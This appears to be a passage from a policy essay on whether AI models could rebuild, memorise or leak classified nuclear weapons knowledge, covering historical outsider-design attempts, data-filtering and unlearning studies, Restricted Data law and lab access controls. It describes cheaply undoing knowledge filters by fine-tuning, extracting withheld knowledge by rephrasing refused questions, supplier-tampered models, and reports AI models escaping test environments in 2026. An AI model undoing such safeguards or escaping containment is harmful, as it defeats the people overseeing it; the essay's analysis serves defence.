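The designers' testimony supports this. They told MacKenzie that small changes matter fairly little in larger, simpler weapons but can have large effects on the performance of modern ones. They also rely on past tests to check their computer codes. Between 10% and 30% of US tests were done to investigate the physics rather than to try out a weapon. That is roughly 100 to 300 explosions, many times North Korea's total number of tests.

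Iraq offers some evidence from outside the American labs. It probably wanted a bomb that a Scud missile could carry, and its designers seem not to have been confident that they could make a powerful one within that limit. Inspectors thought the resulting design was dangerous to handle, and one said he wouldn't want to be around if it fell off his desk. Test data might have helped the Iraqis find a safer design, but so might more experienced staff.

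China tested its first hydrogen bomb three years after its first atomic bomb, while the United States took seven years. China apparently did this without American data, so even an advanced weapon does not strictly require the US archive. But the designers were more confident that written knowledge was enough for the step from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb than for building the first atomic bomb. If they are right, access to secret documents, or to a model trained on them, may save the most work in that second step.

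The claim that data hardly matters for a crude bomb is also less certain than it sounds. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that someone with stolen nuclear material could build one using readily available equipment and knowledge. Teller dismissed the idea of a garage-built bomb as a myth, and Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, which stressed that the work needs specialists in several fields. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not rule out a crude device that takes short cuts, and they say South Africa's programme took some.

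Past programmes had little reason to save money on design, because weapons-usable material cost so much more. If a group could buy that material illegally, design would be a much larger share of the remaining work, and help from documents or AI would matter more.

### Could AI help to produce the material?

Khan's career suggests that information can make enrichment or reprocessing much easier, though the materials argument assumes it can do little. According to Dennis, Pakistan appears to have gained its knowledge of enrichment through Khan's work at URENCO, a European enrichment company. That knowledge addressed the hardest part of building a bomb and was probably worth more to Pakistan than the Chinese bomb design. But Khan also brought experience, which a stolen file would not have included.

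An AI model might shorten the slowest stage of a weapons programme by training plant operators or helping them find faults, though this is the most speculative part of the reply to the sceptics. Anthropic warns that reactors and weapons rely on the same physics, and that more capable models might give users dangerous technical knowledge, but this warning is not evidence that a model has made enrichment easier. AI advice also would not supply the uranium or the centrifuges, and satellites could still photograph the buildings. The bigger risk is that other governments would have less time to react to what they saw. If a model cut the work from, say, ten years to five, they would have half as long.

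## Could the withheld knowledge be rebuilt outside?

A government can keep its archive locked up and still lose its secrets if someone outside works them out from public physics. Opinions on the data chokepoint first divide over this possibility. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, assumes that a model must be given nuclear secrets before it can reveal them. The opposite view is that textbooks, journals and declassified reports already contain most of the pieces, and that a good enough reader can put them together. Physicists, a student and a journalist all tried this decades before AI models could attempt it.

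### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, Lawrence Livermore asked two physicists fresh out of graduate school to design a nuclear weapon without using any secret information. US officials worried about how many more countries might build the bomb, and they called the next one the "Nth country". The National Security Archive (2025), an organisation that publishes declassified documents, has put the main reports online, though government reviewers removed most of their content.

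The two physicists were David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers and technical support, as long as the help was unclassified. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because an experienced designer's facial expression might have revealed that an idea was right. The team still needed Q clearances, since any weapon design they produced would be classified from the moment they created it.

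The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It took three person-years, and the team held a "hypothetical test" of the final design in April 1967. Dobson and Selden learned whether the weapon would have worked only after their last briefing at Livermore. According to Dobson, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The weapon would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck.

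This success may overstate how easily others could do the same. Frank did not think just any three physicists could have managed it, and he put the team in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The team also worked inside a weapons laboratory and reported "possible security leaks" there and in the open literature, so they may not have been fully cut off from secret information. Livermore included a critique by F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain in the report, but the Nuclear Museum notes that heavy redaction makes their objections hard to make out.

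One criticism that survived the redaction suggests that an outsider could work faster than the team did. The team chose the harder of two approaches from 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and admitted that the other would have taken much less time. Eby and Germain pointed out that a government might care more about quick results.

The report also supports the argument that materials are the main obstacle. The design took three person-years, but the report estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million and take several hundred people to run.

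The most important finding for the chokepoint concerns the next step, a thermonuclear weapon. Dobson and his colleagues thought their own design was credible without a test, but added that "we see no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". They made that judgment after showing how much they could design from public information, although they had not tried to design a thermonuclear weapon.

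### A student paper and a magazine article

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper to show that secrecy gave little protection. He used textbooks, declassified reports and inquiries to companies that sold relevant materials, according to Briefly's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge*. The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to advise him but said he would not give him any classified information. Phillips called himself a below-average student and concluded that almost any intelligent person could do the same.

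Officials considered Phillips's paper sensitive enough to classify, but that doesn't show that the bomb would have worked. The paper is therefore weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment, in which experienced designers examined the result.

The *Progressive* case began in 1979, when the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article about the hydrogen bomb for the magazine of that name. He had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and collected public information. The government conceded that the information was public, but argued that nobody had put certain concepts together before. Princeton CITP recounts that a federal judge, with some apprehension, temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the article.

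Morland's case shows that combining public facts can reveal something the government still considers secret, even about advanced weapons. But explaining how a weapon works is much easier than producing a design that an engineer could build. Morland had also talked to people who knew the secrets, the kind of contact that Livermore had tried to prevent. By suing, the government signalled that the article was at least partly right, which Morland could not have proved alone.

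### Can a model combine scattered hints?

Even if an AI developer deletes every document that states a dangerous fact, the remaining documents may still imply it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can infer facts that their training data only implies. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on statements of how far an unnamed "City 50337" was from various known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement identified the city as Paris, but distances to a few known places are enough to fix a location, so the statements together implied it.

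The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances again or letting it reason in writing. They used five cities and about 5,000 statements per city. Ten fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average. In other tasks, the model worked out simple arithmetic functions from pairs of inputs and outputs, but it struggled with more complicated ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both.

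This shows that deleting explicit statements is not always enough, but a weapon design is much harder to infer than a city's identity. The model had already been trained on text about Paris and only had to match a new label to it, whereas a secret result from weapons physics may have no counterpart in public text. The researchers had also chosen data that pointed to one answer. If the public evidence on a weapons question fits five answers equally well, better reasoning cannot identify the right one. The researchers thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage this kind of inference in situations that matter for safety.

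Working out a design also means linking many facts in sequence, which models do badly when they can't write out their reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models with written reasoning turned off, after checking that they knew each fact separately. Three large open models answered from memory between 37% and 64% of questions that required two facts, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" On questions that required four or more facts, none got above 12%.

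The decline is steeper than independent errors would explain, at least for the best model. A two-fact question requires one link and a four-fact question requires three. If the model made each link correctly 64% of the time, it would get 0.64³, or about 26%, of the four-fact questions right.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) offers an explanation. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. The lower layers can find the intermediate answer (the director's name), but the upper layers have mostly learned to output such answers rather than reason further with them. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), earlier research found that models get steadily better at drawing a conclusion from a single fact as they get larger, but still struggle to chain several facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion weights did no better than guessing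 on a simple two-step question, even when the prompt contained the facts.

These weaknesses offer little protection against someone trying to rebuild secret knowledge, because that person would let the model reason in writing. The model can then recall one fact, write it down and use it in the next step. Detkov and colleagues found that the same three models linked facts far more reliably when the prompt supplied them, with at least 94% accuracy for up to three facts. Tests of silent inference are more useful for judging what a model might learn without its developer noticing. They probably underestimate what a determined user could get out of it.

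### Models trained on filtered data

Researchers can also study the question by removing a subject from a model's training data and seeing how much the model still learns about it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document with two or more terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

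The test used questions on biology that is a proxy for dangerous knowledge but is not very dangerous itself. When models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects did not noticeably drop. So models of this size did not reconstruct the missing biology from the remaining 92% of the documents.

That result is encouraging for anyone who relies on withholding data, but the filter removed more than nuclear secrecy does. It could remove a document just for mentioning pathogens more than once, so it took out much of the surrounding science along with the sensitive facts. Secrecy keeps classified test results out of public models but leaves in textbooks on nuclear physics and papers on explosives and shock waves. The Livermore team named that sort of literature as one of their advantages. A closer comparison would remove only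 the sensitive results and leave all the surrounding science.

A larger model might need fewer hints, and a study of protein models offers some evidence on this. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They tested how well each model predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

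Larger models therefore learned something about viruses from non-viral data, but they fell further behind models trained on viral data. If the same is true of weapons physics, bigger public models will get better at it while the archive becomes more valuable. However, the effect came mostly from one family of viruses, and predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed.

Earlier experiments with Evo 2 had shown that fine-tuning can restore missing data, and Maiwald and colleagues calculated the cost. Restoring their largest model's performance on viral proteins took $47–79 of computing time. They estimate that a similar attack on the language models in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 if the attacker has suitable texts. At that price, a leaked nuclear dataset could quickly be turned into a capable model, so protecting the archive matters much more than limiting access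 to computers.

Developers can make withheld knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interrupted ordinary training with steps that push the model away from the unwanted knowledge. In the notation used earlier, these steps add *η*∇*L* to the weights instead of subtracting it. For a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to undo this protection as to undo filtering alone. A company could not apply this method directly to nuclear secrets, because the method requires examples of the knowledge to be removed.

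It is uncertain how far these results apply to nuclear weapons. The models are much smaller than the best commercial ones, and some of the tests removed material that has little to do with weapons. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used models of up to 254 million weights and removed Spanish text or Wikipedia's biology articles, which it cautions are stand-ins for dangerous material. The *Deep Ignorance* questions test recall of facts, but designing a weapon also requires calculation and judgment, and a model that can't recall a number may still be able to calculate it.

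A model that seems to have worked out withheld knowledge may instead have memorized it from its training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) mentions that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that was "seemingly not present" in their training data. One possible explanation is that a filter misses a sentence in an otherwise harmless document. This is especially hard to rule out for nuclear weapons, because a company cannot search its data for secrets it isn't allowed to know.

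### What developers disclose

Companies usually publish a system card or technical report with a new model, describing how they tested it and what risks they found. These documents often group nuclear weapons with other weapons. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is unclear from this statement how much of the concern was nuclear. OpenAI took similar precautions for ChatGPT Agent that year, but only "in the Biological and Chemical domain".

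Companies give even less detail about what they remove from training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mentioned filtering out harmful material, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or whether the filtering had worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific. Beam's developers filtered out duplicates, personal data and sexual or similarly unsuitable content, but put off filtering for individual harms until future models. If that is typical, much of the nuclear weapons information in public models depends on what happens to be on the internet.

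Anthropic has worked with NNSA since April 2024 to test its models for nuclear risks. It has published an accuracy figure for the resulting classifier, but the figure measures how well the classifier sorts conversations, not what Claude knows. The barrier depends on whether a model can derive a weapons result that isn't public, and none of these disclosures shows whether one can.

### Finding an answer is easier than checking it

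A model might produce a correct answer to a weapons question without anyone outside government being able to tell. Suppose, as an invented example, that each answer it gives to a hard design question has a 30% chance of being right. Someone who asks ten times and gets independent answers has a chance of

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

of receiving at least one correct answer. But if the user can't tell which one it is and picks at random, the chance of success is still 30%.

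In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the work. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes using such checks to test whether AI can make real discoveries. Researchers would make a model forget a known result and everything that leads to it, give it only basic tools, and ask it to derive the result again. An outside check, such as software that verifies proofs, would show whether it had succeeded. For a complete nuclear weapon, the equivalent check is an explosive test or a comparison with the records of earlier tests. The Livermore physicists needed Frank, who had years of experience in weapons design, to tell them they had succeeded.

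An outsider can use public physics to rule out absurd answers and experiments without nuclear material to test some parts. Comparing several models helps less because models, like simulation codes, may share the same mistakes. A group that wants a single crude device might also accept a risk of failure that a government building a missile warhead would not.

China's 45 tests may be too few to train a large model, but their records could still be useful for checking a model's answers, since checking an answer can take much less data than learning it. A state with its own records could let a public model suggest ideas and use the records to reject the bad ones, which further weakens the monopoly claim.

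### Can a public model's output be Restricted Data?

Nuclear weapons information is legally born secret, even when a model derives it from public sources. Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton CITP think there is a "high chance" that a court would hold a developer liable if its model combined public sources into weapons information. The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe it will be used to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law, so the government could try to block a model's release.

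Developers could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger, since several have warned about it. Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in the Progressive case more or less inferred "reason to believe" from the harmfulness of the information, and they suggest that a developer's own warnings would make this inference easier. That would discourage companies from testing their models carefully and publishing the risks, because doing so would produce evidence against them that a less careful company wouldn't create.

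The law may treat open and closed models differently. With a closed model, users send questions to the company's computers and never get the weights. The company can block dangerous answers, so Zhang and Henderson think perhaps only the outputs would be secret. An open model's users can download the weights and remove any filter. If they can retrieve nuclear secrets from the weights, the model, or the part that holds the information, might be secret from the moment of training. The company could then break the law by publishing the weights, even if nobody had asked the model about weapons. A court order would come too late once people around the world had copies.

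It is unclear how a company would know that its model had produced Restricted Data. Only officials with access to classified guidance can say for certain whether an answer is Restricted Data, and saying that it is would confirm that the answer is right. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and give smaller companies a way to have their models tested, because informal conversations will work only for a few large companies. States may not be able to set these rules themselves, because the Act has no clause that preserves state law on nuclear information and so may override it.

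The main objection to the born-secret doctrine is that it conflicts with the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of orders that prevent publication in advance, and the doctrine goes further by covering ideas that people work out for themselves. Critics say the government may punish an employee who leaks a secret, but should not be able to forbid a citizen, or a company's software, from drawing conclusions from published sources. Supporters reply that preventing nuclear attacks is about as strong a reason as a government can have to restrict speech.

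The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* later in 1979, after a newspaper printed similar material, and the magazine published Morland's article. No appeals court ruled on whether the doctrine was constitutional, and the temporary order does not bind other judges, so Zhang and Henderson's "high chance" seems too confident.

AI also raises questions that no court faced in 1979, such as whether a file of weights counts as speech and who is speaking when a model answers. The government could at least rely on a statute. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study of how the United States could restrict dangerous AI research, argues that the authority to do so must come from Congress and treats the Act as a precedent.

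Winning in court might not achieve much. An American order can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model, and a lawsuit would draw attention to the model that had the secret. Zhang and Henderson wonder whether restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct it. They suggest paying more attention to later steps, which for nuclear weapons would mainly mean obtaining the uranium and plutonium.

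### An experiment that could settle it

The government could measure directly how much of the archive a public model can rebuild. Staff would carry a copy of the model into an enclave, and cleared scientists would then do the following:

1. Write questions whose answers are in the archive and, as far as they can establish, nowhere in public. Otherwise the test would partly measure what the model had read.
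2. Let the model reason at length and use a copy of the open literature and ordinary scientific software, as a determined outsider would.
3. Score its answers against the archive, separately for simple and advanced weapons.
4. Give the same questions to physicists who have seen only open sources, and to the same model with the relevant classified documents in its prompt.

The physicists' results would show whether AI adds anything to what the Livermore team could do. The version with classified documents would show how much of the gap comes from missing data and how much from weak reasoning. With 400 questions and a score of about 50%, chance alone could shift the score by roughly five percentage points either way, so even a moderate difference would be visible. The scientists would also have to ask the model to rate its confidence. If it gave the same confidence ratings to right and wrong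 answers, an outsider would still have trouble using it.

A low score would support the view that secrecy keeps the knowledge out of public models, but only until the next generation of models. If the score were high, withholding the archive would no longer do much except stop outsiders from checking their results. Either way, someone would have to repeat the test for every important new model.

For some time, the government has had the main things it needs to test this. A presidential memorandum in October 2024 told the Department of Energy to develop classified tests of AI models, including tests that use Restricted Data. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA had by then been testing Claude 3 Sonnet for months, in what Anthropic believed was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. NNSA may therefore already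 know, in part, whether the withheld knowledge could be rebuilt outside government networks.

The government would have good reasons not to publish its test results for public models. A list of questions and correct answers would be secret, but even scores by topic would help an adversary. Outsiders can't check a model's answers themselves, so if they learned that a certain public model was right about one subject 90% of the time, they would know which model to ask and which answers to trust.

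Livermore's experiment set the precedent. Officials classified everything about it as Secret/Restricted Data except that the team had used open sources and that it had succeeded. Half a century later, a member of the public asked NNSA for the full report through MuckRock, a website for records requests. The agency replied that it had found the document, but that the declassification review would not be finished "for quite a long time".

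## Can a model trained on the data be kept inside?

Outsiders could get the archive without rebuilding it if it leaked through the companies that help the government use it. Heidy Khlaaf raised this worry in the same WIRED article in which she criticised Anthropic's filter, asking whether largely unregulated private companies should have access to such sensitive data.

AI companies are also obvious targets for spies. Jacob Wentz of CSIS writes that FBI officials have warned that China and other states are going after US AI firms, and that OpenAI has reported breaches of its systems. The classified weapons networks are air-gapped, but staff often prepare data, train models and share files in less restricted places. An intruder who only wanted a company's commercial secrets could pick up information about nuclear work there. The United States might then mistake industrial espionage for reconnaissance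 of its nuclear systems and retaliate more strongly than it otherwise would.

Spies can also avoid the best-defended networks. Wentz cites Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China, which used stolen API keys (credentials that let one program use another) and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. He still supports the partnerships, but wants the most sensitive information to stay at the laboratories.

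Khlaaf is right that American law puts few limits on how companies build AI models, but the rules on Restricted Data in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) apply to any corporation with access to it. Private companies already have such access, since contractors run all three weapons laboratories. Unlike those contractors, an AI company mainly serves other customers, and its product can retain the data it works with.

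### The Pentagon's plan

The Pentagon's 2026 plan to let AI companies train models on classified information raises the same concerns, though the data would be mostly military intelligence, not warhead designs. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the companies would train separate copies of their models in a secure data centre, and the Pentagon would remain the sole owner of the data. Company employees would need a clearance to see the data and would see it only in rare cases.

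This is a good answer to the fear that secrets will end up in a public chatbot, but it does less to prevent leaks inside the government. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy efforts at Google and OpenAI, points out that if the whole department shared one model, staff could get information from it that they are not cleared to see.

Officials also argue, as Williams did for the S/RD cloud, that they need the companies' help to keep up, and the Pentagon wants more suppliers. Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies on 1 May 2026 to put their models on its classified networks. Those agreements were for using models, which doesn't require training them on secrets.

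Anthropic was missing because it had insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused the terms, declared the company a supply chain risk and began replacing its models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said relying on a single model had been a mistake.

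More suppliers would make the government less dependent on each one but give spies more companies to attack. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how quickly a partner can become an opponent in court. If the Pentagon had trained Anthropic's model on classified data, it would have had to abandon the trained weights or fight for the right to keep using them.

### What changes when data enters the weights

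Training combines many documents in one file, which is easy to copy. A model with 8 billion weights, one of the sizes used for Chandler, takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on a cheap memory stick. The 150 million tokens that Sandia first contributed from its own data would be roughly 600 megabytes of plain text, at four characters per token, so the file is large enough to hold that text many times over. Training does not store documents as plain text, and the weights must also hold everything the model learned earlier, but file size alone would not prevent the model from memorising a lot.

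A model can also connect facts that the laboratories keep apart. Suppose one group knows how many of a certain part a factory delivers each month, and another knows how many each weapon uses. Anyone with both numbers can work out how many weapons the factory can supply. The regulation already covers this problem for documents. A model trained on both groups' files might make the connection for any user who asked.

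*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) suggested that future models might piece together a military strategy or a business secret from scattered data. The experiment with the unnamed city has since shown that a model can make simple connections of this kind.

Need-to-know is hard to enforce because every user gets answers from the same weights. *No More, No Less* (2026) points out that putting less information in the prompt doesn't remove anything from the model. Training the model to refuse certain questions doesn't remove the knowledge either, so a determined user may be able to get it by rephrasing them.

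Language models can repeat their training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages word for word, including some that appeared in only one training document. They later found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to reproduce a passage if it occurs many times in the training data.

A laboratory could test for this with canaries, which are made-up phrases that researchers insert into the training data. They check whether the model is more likely to produce those phrases than similar ones that were not in the data. *DOMBA* (2024) uses this test. The test works well for exact wording but can miss a secret that the model paraphrases.

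Chandler's developers, too, will keep working to ensure the model does not "memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it", according to Sandia Lab News. That distinction would be useful for copyright, which protects the wording of a text, but Restricted Data law protects the information itself. A model that understands why a certain part failed may reveal a secret without repeating a sentence from the report.

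### How the government would classify the weights

No published federal rule appears to cover how to classify weights trained on Restricted Data. The closest documents address what people may put into an AI system and include little about what training produces.

In March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the handling of classified information across the government, issued a notice on AI. ISOO (2026) bars agency staff from putting classified information into any AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to a network not approved for such data. The notice distinguishes systems that learn from their users from those that change only when a developer updates them, but it doesn't explain how to classify a system that has learned classified information. It is based on the executive order for ordinary classified information,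 not on the Atomic Energy Act.

The Department of Energy's policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires staff to respect the markings on any data they use for training. It also requires controls on who may train or fine-tune a model to match the sensitivity of the data. But the policy excludes basic and applied research, as well as AI that forms part of a national security system, so much of the laboratories' weapons work probably falls outside it.

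That leaves the general regulation, under which a trained reviewer, called a derivative classifier, normally compares a document with a classification guide and marks it. The department may have an unpublished guide that covers weights. If it doesn't, a new set of weights would go to the director of the Office of Classification, and staff would have to protect it as at least Secret/Restricted Data in the meantime. The director has 30 days to find out whether existing guidance applies, and must report the result of any new decision within 90 days of receiving the material.

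The director might classify the weights at a higher level than any single document in the training data. Under the regulation's rule on compilation, a large collection can be more sensitive than its parts because of how complete it is or how someone selected the material. That rule could well apply to a model trained on the whole archive.

The rules for drafts fit AI models less well. Staff can treat unfinished material as a "working paper", protected at its highest possible classification, for up to 180 days after the last change. They need a formal review after that, or earlier if they file it permanently or release it outside the group developing it. If retraining counts as a change, a team could keep postponing the review by retraining its model every three months.

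Everforth ECS, a technology contractor, says that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". This is a sensible precaution but not an official rule, and it makes mistakes disruptive. A Canisius University blog post describes a model approved for Secret data that gives a Top Secret answer. According to the post, the model itself would then be Top Secret, and staff would have to take it offline and clean the machine. The archive contains decades of inconsistent labels, so a single mislabelled report could cause this.

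The laboratories could avoid that problem by classifying every model at the highest level from the start. But then many of the engineers the models are supposed to help could not use them.

### Limiting what each user can learn

Retrieval that checks permissions is the best protection against a colleague who asks for information they aren't allowed to see, because the secret documents never enter the model's weights. Los Alamos uses it in Terrier, and companies sell similar systems to defence agencies. Brian Raymond, chief executive of the software company Unstructured, says in The News' *Can AI protect classified data?* that this kind of retrieval limits analysts to the data their jobs allow.

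That claim holds only if the labels are right. Even then, a user may be allowed to read two documents separately but not to know what they reveal together. Tight permissions also make the answers worse. Emily Harding, also of CSIS, calls this a Catch-22, because giving an AI system too much data creates a security risk and giving it too little makes it less useful.

A laboratory could instead train a separate model for each compartment. DOMBA's developers tried one model per access level and found that it could make the models much less useful, because each had too little data. The number of models is another problem. If there are ten compartments and users can have access to any combination of them, there are

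2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

possible sets of permissions. *No More, No Less* rejects a separate model for every user as too expensive.

Adapters, the small add-ons described earlier, take fewer resources. Ten compartments would need only ten adapters on top of one unclassified model, and software could load the ones each user is allowed to use. But an adapter trained on one compartment doesn't learn how its facts relate to those in another, so a designer with access to both might get two incomplete answers.

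DOMBA's own solution is to train two models on different groups of documents and combine their predictions. For each possible next word, the result stays close to the lower of the two models' probabilities. Suppose the first model has read a secret value and gives it a probability of 0.9, while the second has never seen it and gives it 0.001. Their harmonic mean, one way of combining them, is

2 × 0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 + 0.001) ≈ 0.002

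The combined model will almost never state the secret. This suits an office assistant that needs to learn the organisation's vocabulary and style from restricted files. The model is much less useful for weapons work, where an engineer often needs facts that appear in only one group of documents. It can also reveal a secret that appears in both groups.

*No More, No Less* proposes leaving the weights unchanged and controlling how the model uses them. One piece of software uses the request and the user's details to determine how much of the model's capability the user needs. Another blocks the internal calculations that exceed that level. The controls can differ for each user and are easy to reverse. They would not stop a thief who copied the weights and ran them without the controls.

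### Keeping data and weights in place

Federated training keeps each laboratory's documents on site, but it produces a shared model. If the model has learned a fact from Livermore's files, a user at Los Alamos may be able to get that fact by asking. The exchange of weights can also reveal information. The server's operator can compare the weights sent to a laboratory with the weights that came back, and the difference depends on that laboratory's data. In small experiments, researchers have reconstructed training examples from a single update. Reconstruction is much harder after thousands of training steps, but it is difficult to rule out completely.

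For Chandler, this is mostly a need-to-know problem, because all three laboratories belong to the same weapons complex. Federated training with a private company or a foreign government would be far riskier.

One-way delivery protects the data from the company that supplies the model. The company brings its weights into the enclave, and nothing comes out, not even chat logs, error reports or retrained weights. Venado works broadly like this, by Williams's account. But the company can't see where the model fails on weapons questions, so it can't fix those failures in the next version unless someone writes an unclassified description of them.

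The laboratory also has to trust what the company delivers. Someone at the company, or a spy in its network, could alter the model so that it gives bad advice on certain subjects. An air gap would keep the model from sending data out but would not make its answers reliable. A laboratory also shouldn't assume that any barrier will hold, because in 2026 AI models escaped from test environments meant to contain them (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

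A model trained on the archive would also need protection against theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research institute RAND describes five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable governments. A model containing weapons secrets belongs at the highest level, since those governments would want it most.

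*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists some measures developers can take: giving people access to the weights only while they need it, checking identities with physical security keys, monitoring how people use their access, and processing data in encrypted form. The paper warns that many people typically get access to a model's weights because so many teams help to build it.

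In one way, a model is easier to guard than the archive. A 2026 follow-up by RAND observes that an organisation can keep weights in one place, whereas research ideas spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The archive is also spread out, in paper, tapes and databases at several sites. But guarding the weights does not stop an authorised user from asking the model questions and writing down the answers, just as Klaus Fuchs leaked information he was authorised to see.

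### Differential privacy

Some organisations limit memorisation with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single record can have much influence on the result of training. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record, and let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

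P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

Here ε limits how much a single record can change the probabilities, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails. Smaller values mean more protection. In practice, the training software limits how far any one example can move the weights at each step, then adds enough random noise to hide that example's contribution.

For example, suppose a laboratory trains a model with ε = 0.1 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, δ = 0. Without a certain report in the training data, there is a 1% chance that the model will state a certain secret number when asked. If the laboratory includes the report, the chance can rise to at most

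1% × e^0.1 ≈ 1.1%

An outsider who got the number from the model could hardly tell whether the report was in the training data.

This works much less well when many documents contain the same number. If *k* documents contain it, the multiplier becomes e^(*k*ε):

| Reports containing the number | Largest possible multiplier | Largest possible chance of stating it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
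| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 40 | 54.6 | 54.6% |

These are upper limits, so the real chance could be much lower. But training is designed to pick up whatever many examples have in common, and with 40 reports the guarantee no longer rules out the model learning a number they share. Removing duplicates would help if the 40 reports were copies of each other, but not if they were different reports that used the same number.

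The laboratory could protect all 40 reports as a group. To keep the multiplier at 1.1 for the group, it would need to set ε to 0.0025, which requires much more noise. The model would then have little chance of learning the number.

Differential privacy lets medical researchers report that a drug works without revealing who took it. It is less suited to weapons research, where the general finding is often the secret. It also hides single records that a laboratory may particularly want its model to learn, such as the only test of a weapon under unusual conditions.

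### One question, two methods

Suppose an engineer at a production plant finds a discoloured seal in an old weapon and wants to know whether inspectors have seen this before and whether it caused any trouble. Suppose also that the archive has 60 reports on discoloured seals from five types of weapon, but the engineer has a need-to-know for only two types, which account for 15 of the reports.

A retrieval system searches those 15 reports and gives the engineer an answer with links. If 5% of discoloured seals go on to leak, the chance that none of the 15 mentions a leak is 46% (0.95¹⁵). The engineer could read all 15 and wrongly conclude that discolouration is harmless. With all 60 reports, the chance of finding no leak falls to about 5%.

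A model fine-tuned on all 60 reports could have learned that some of these seals leak. It could also reveal faults in three types of weapon that the engineer isn't supposed to know about.

| | Retrieval | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Reports behind the answer | 15 | Up to 60 |
| Can the engineer check the answer? | Yes, by following the links | Not from the model alone |
| What could the engineer learn without permission? | Little, if the labels are right | Faults in three other types of weapon |
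| What would a thief get? | Whole documents, if the store is copied | A model that may reveal parts of many documents |
| How does the laboratory remove a mislabelled report? | Delete it from the store and index | Retrain from a clean copy |
| What happens when the supplier changes? | A new model reads the same store | The laboratory has to train the new model |

The fine-tuned model has an advantage only if it learned the correct pattern from the reports. Three reports of leaks among 60 are easy to miss in a large training set, and the model might produce a confident answer that the seals are safe, with no links for the engineer to check. Retrieval misses reports more predictably, because the laboratory knows which ones the engineer can't see.

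Retrieval is the better choice for this question if the laboratory has a person decide what information passes from one group to another. A specialist with access to all five types of weapon could read the 60 reports and write a short warning that discoloured seals sometimes leak, leaving out where it happened. The retrieval system could show that warning to every engineer who needs it. This takes longer than asking a model.

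Retrieval would not be enough if the engineer asked how the seal would behave at an untested temperature. No report would contain the answer, so the laboratory would need a surrogate model trained on simulations and measurements. The laboratory could limit the damage from a leak by training the surrogate only on data about that type of weapon and giving access only to people already allowed to see the data.

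## Can the government lend its knowledge without releasing the data?

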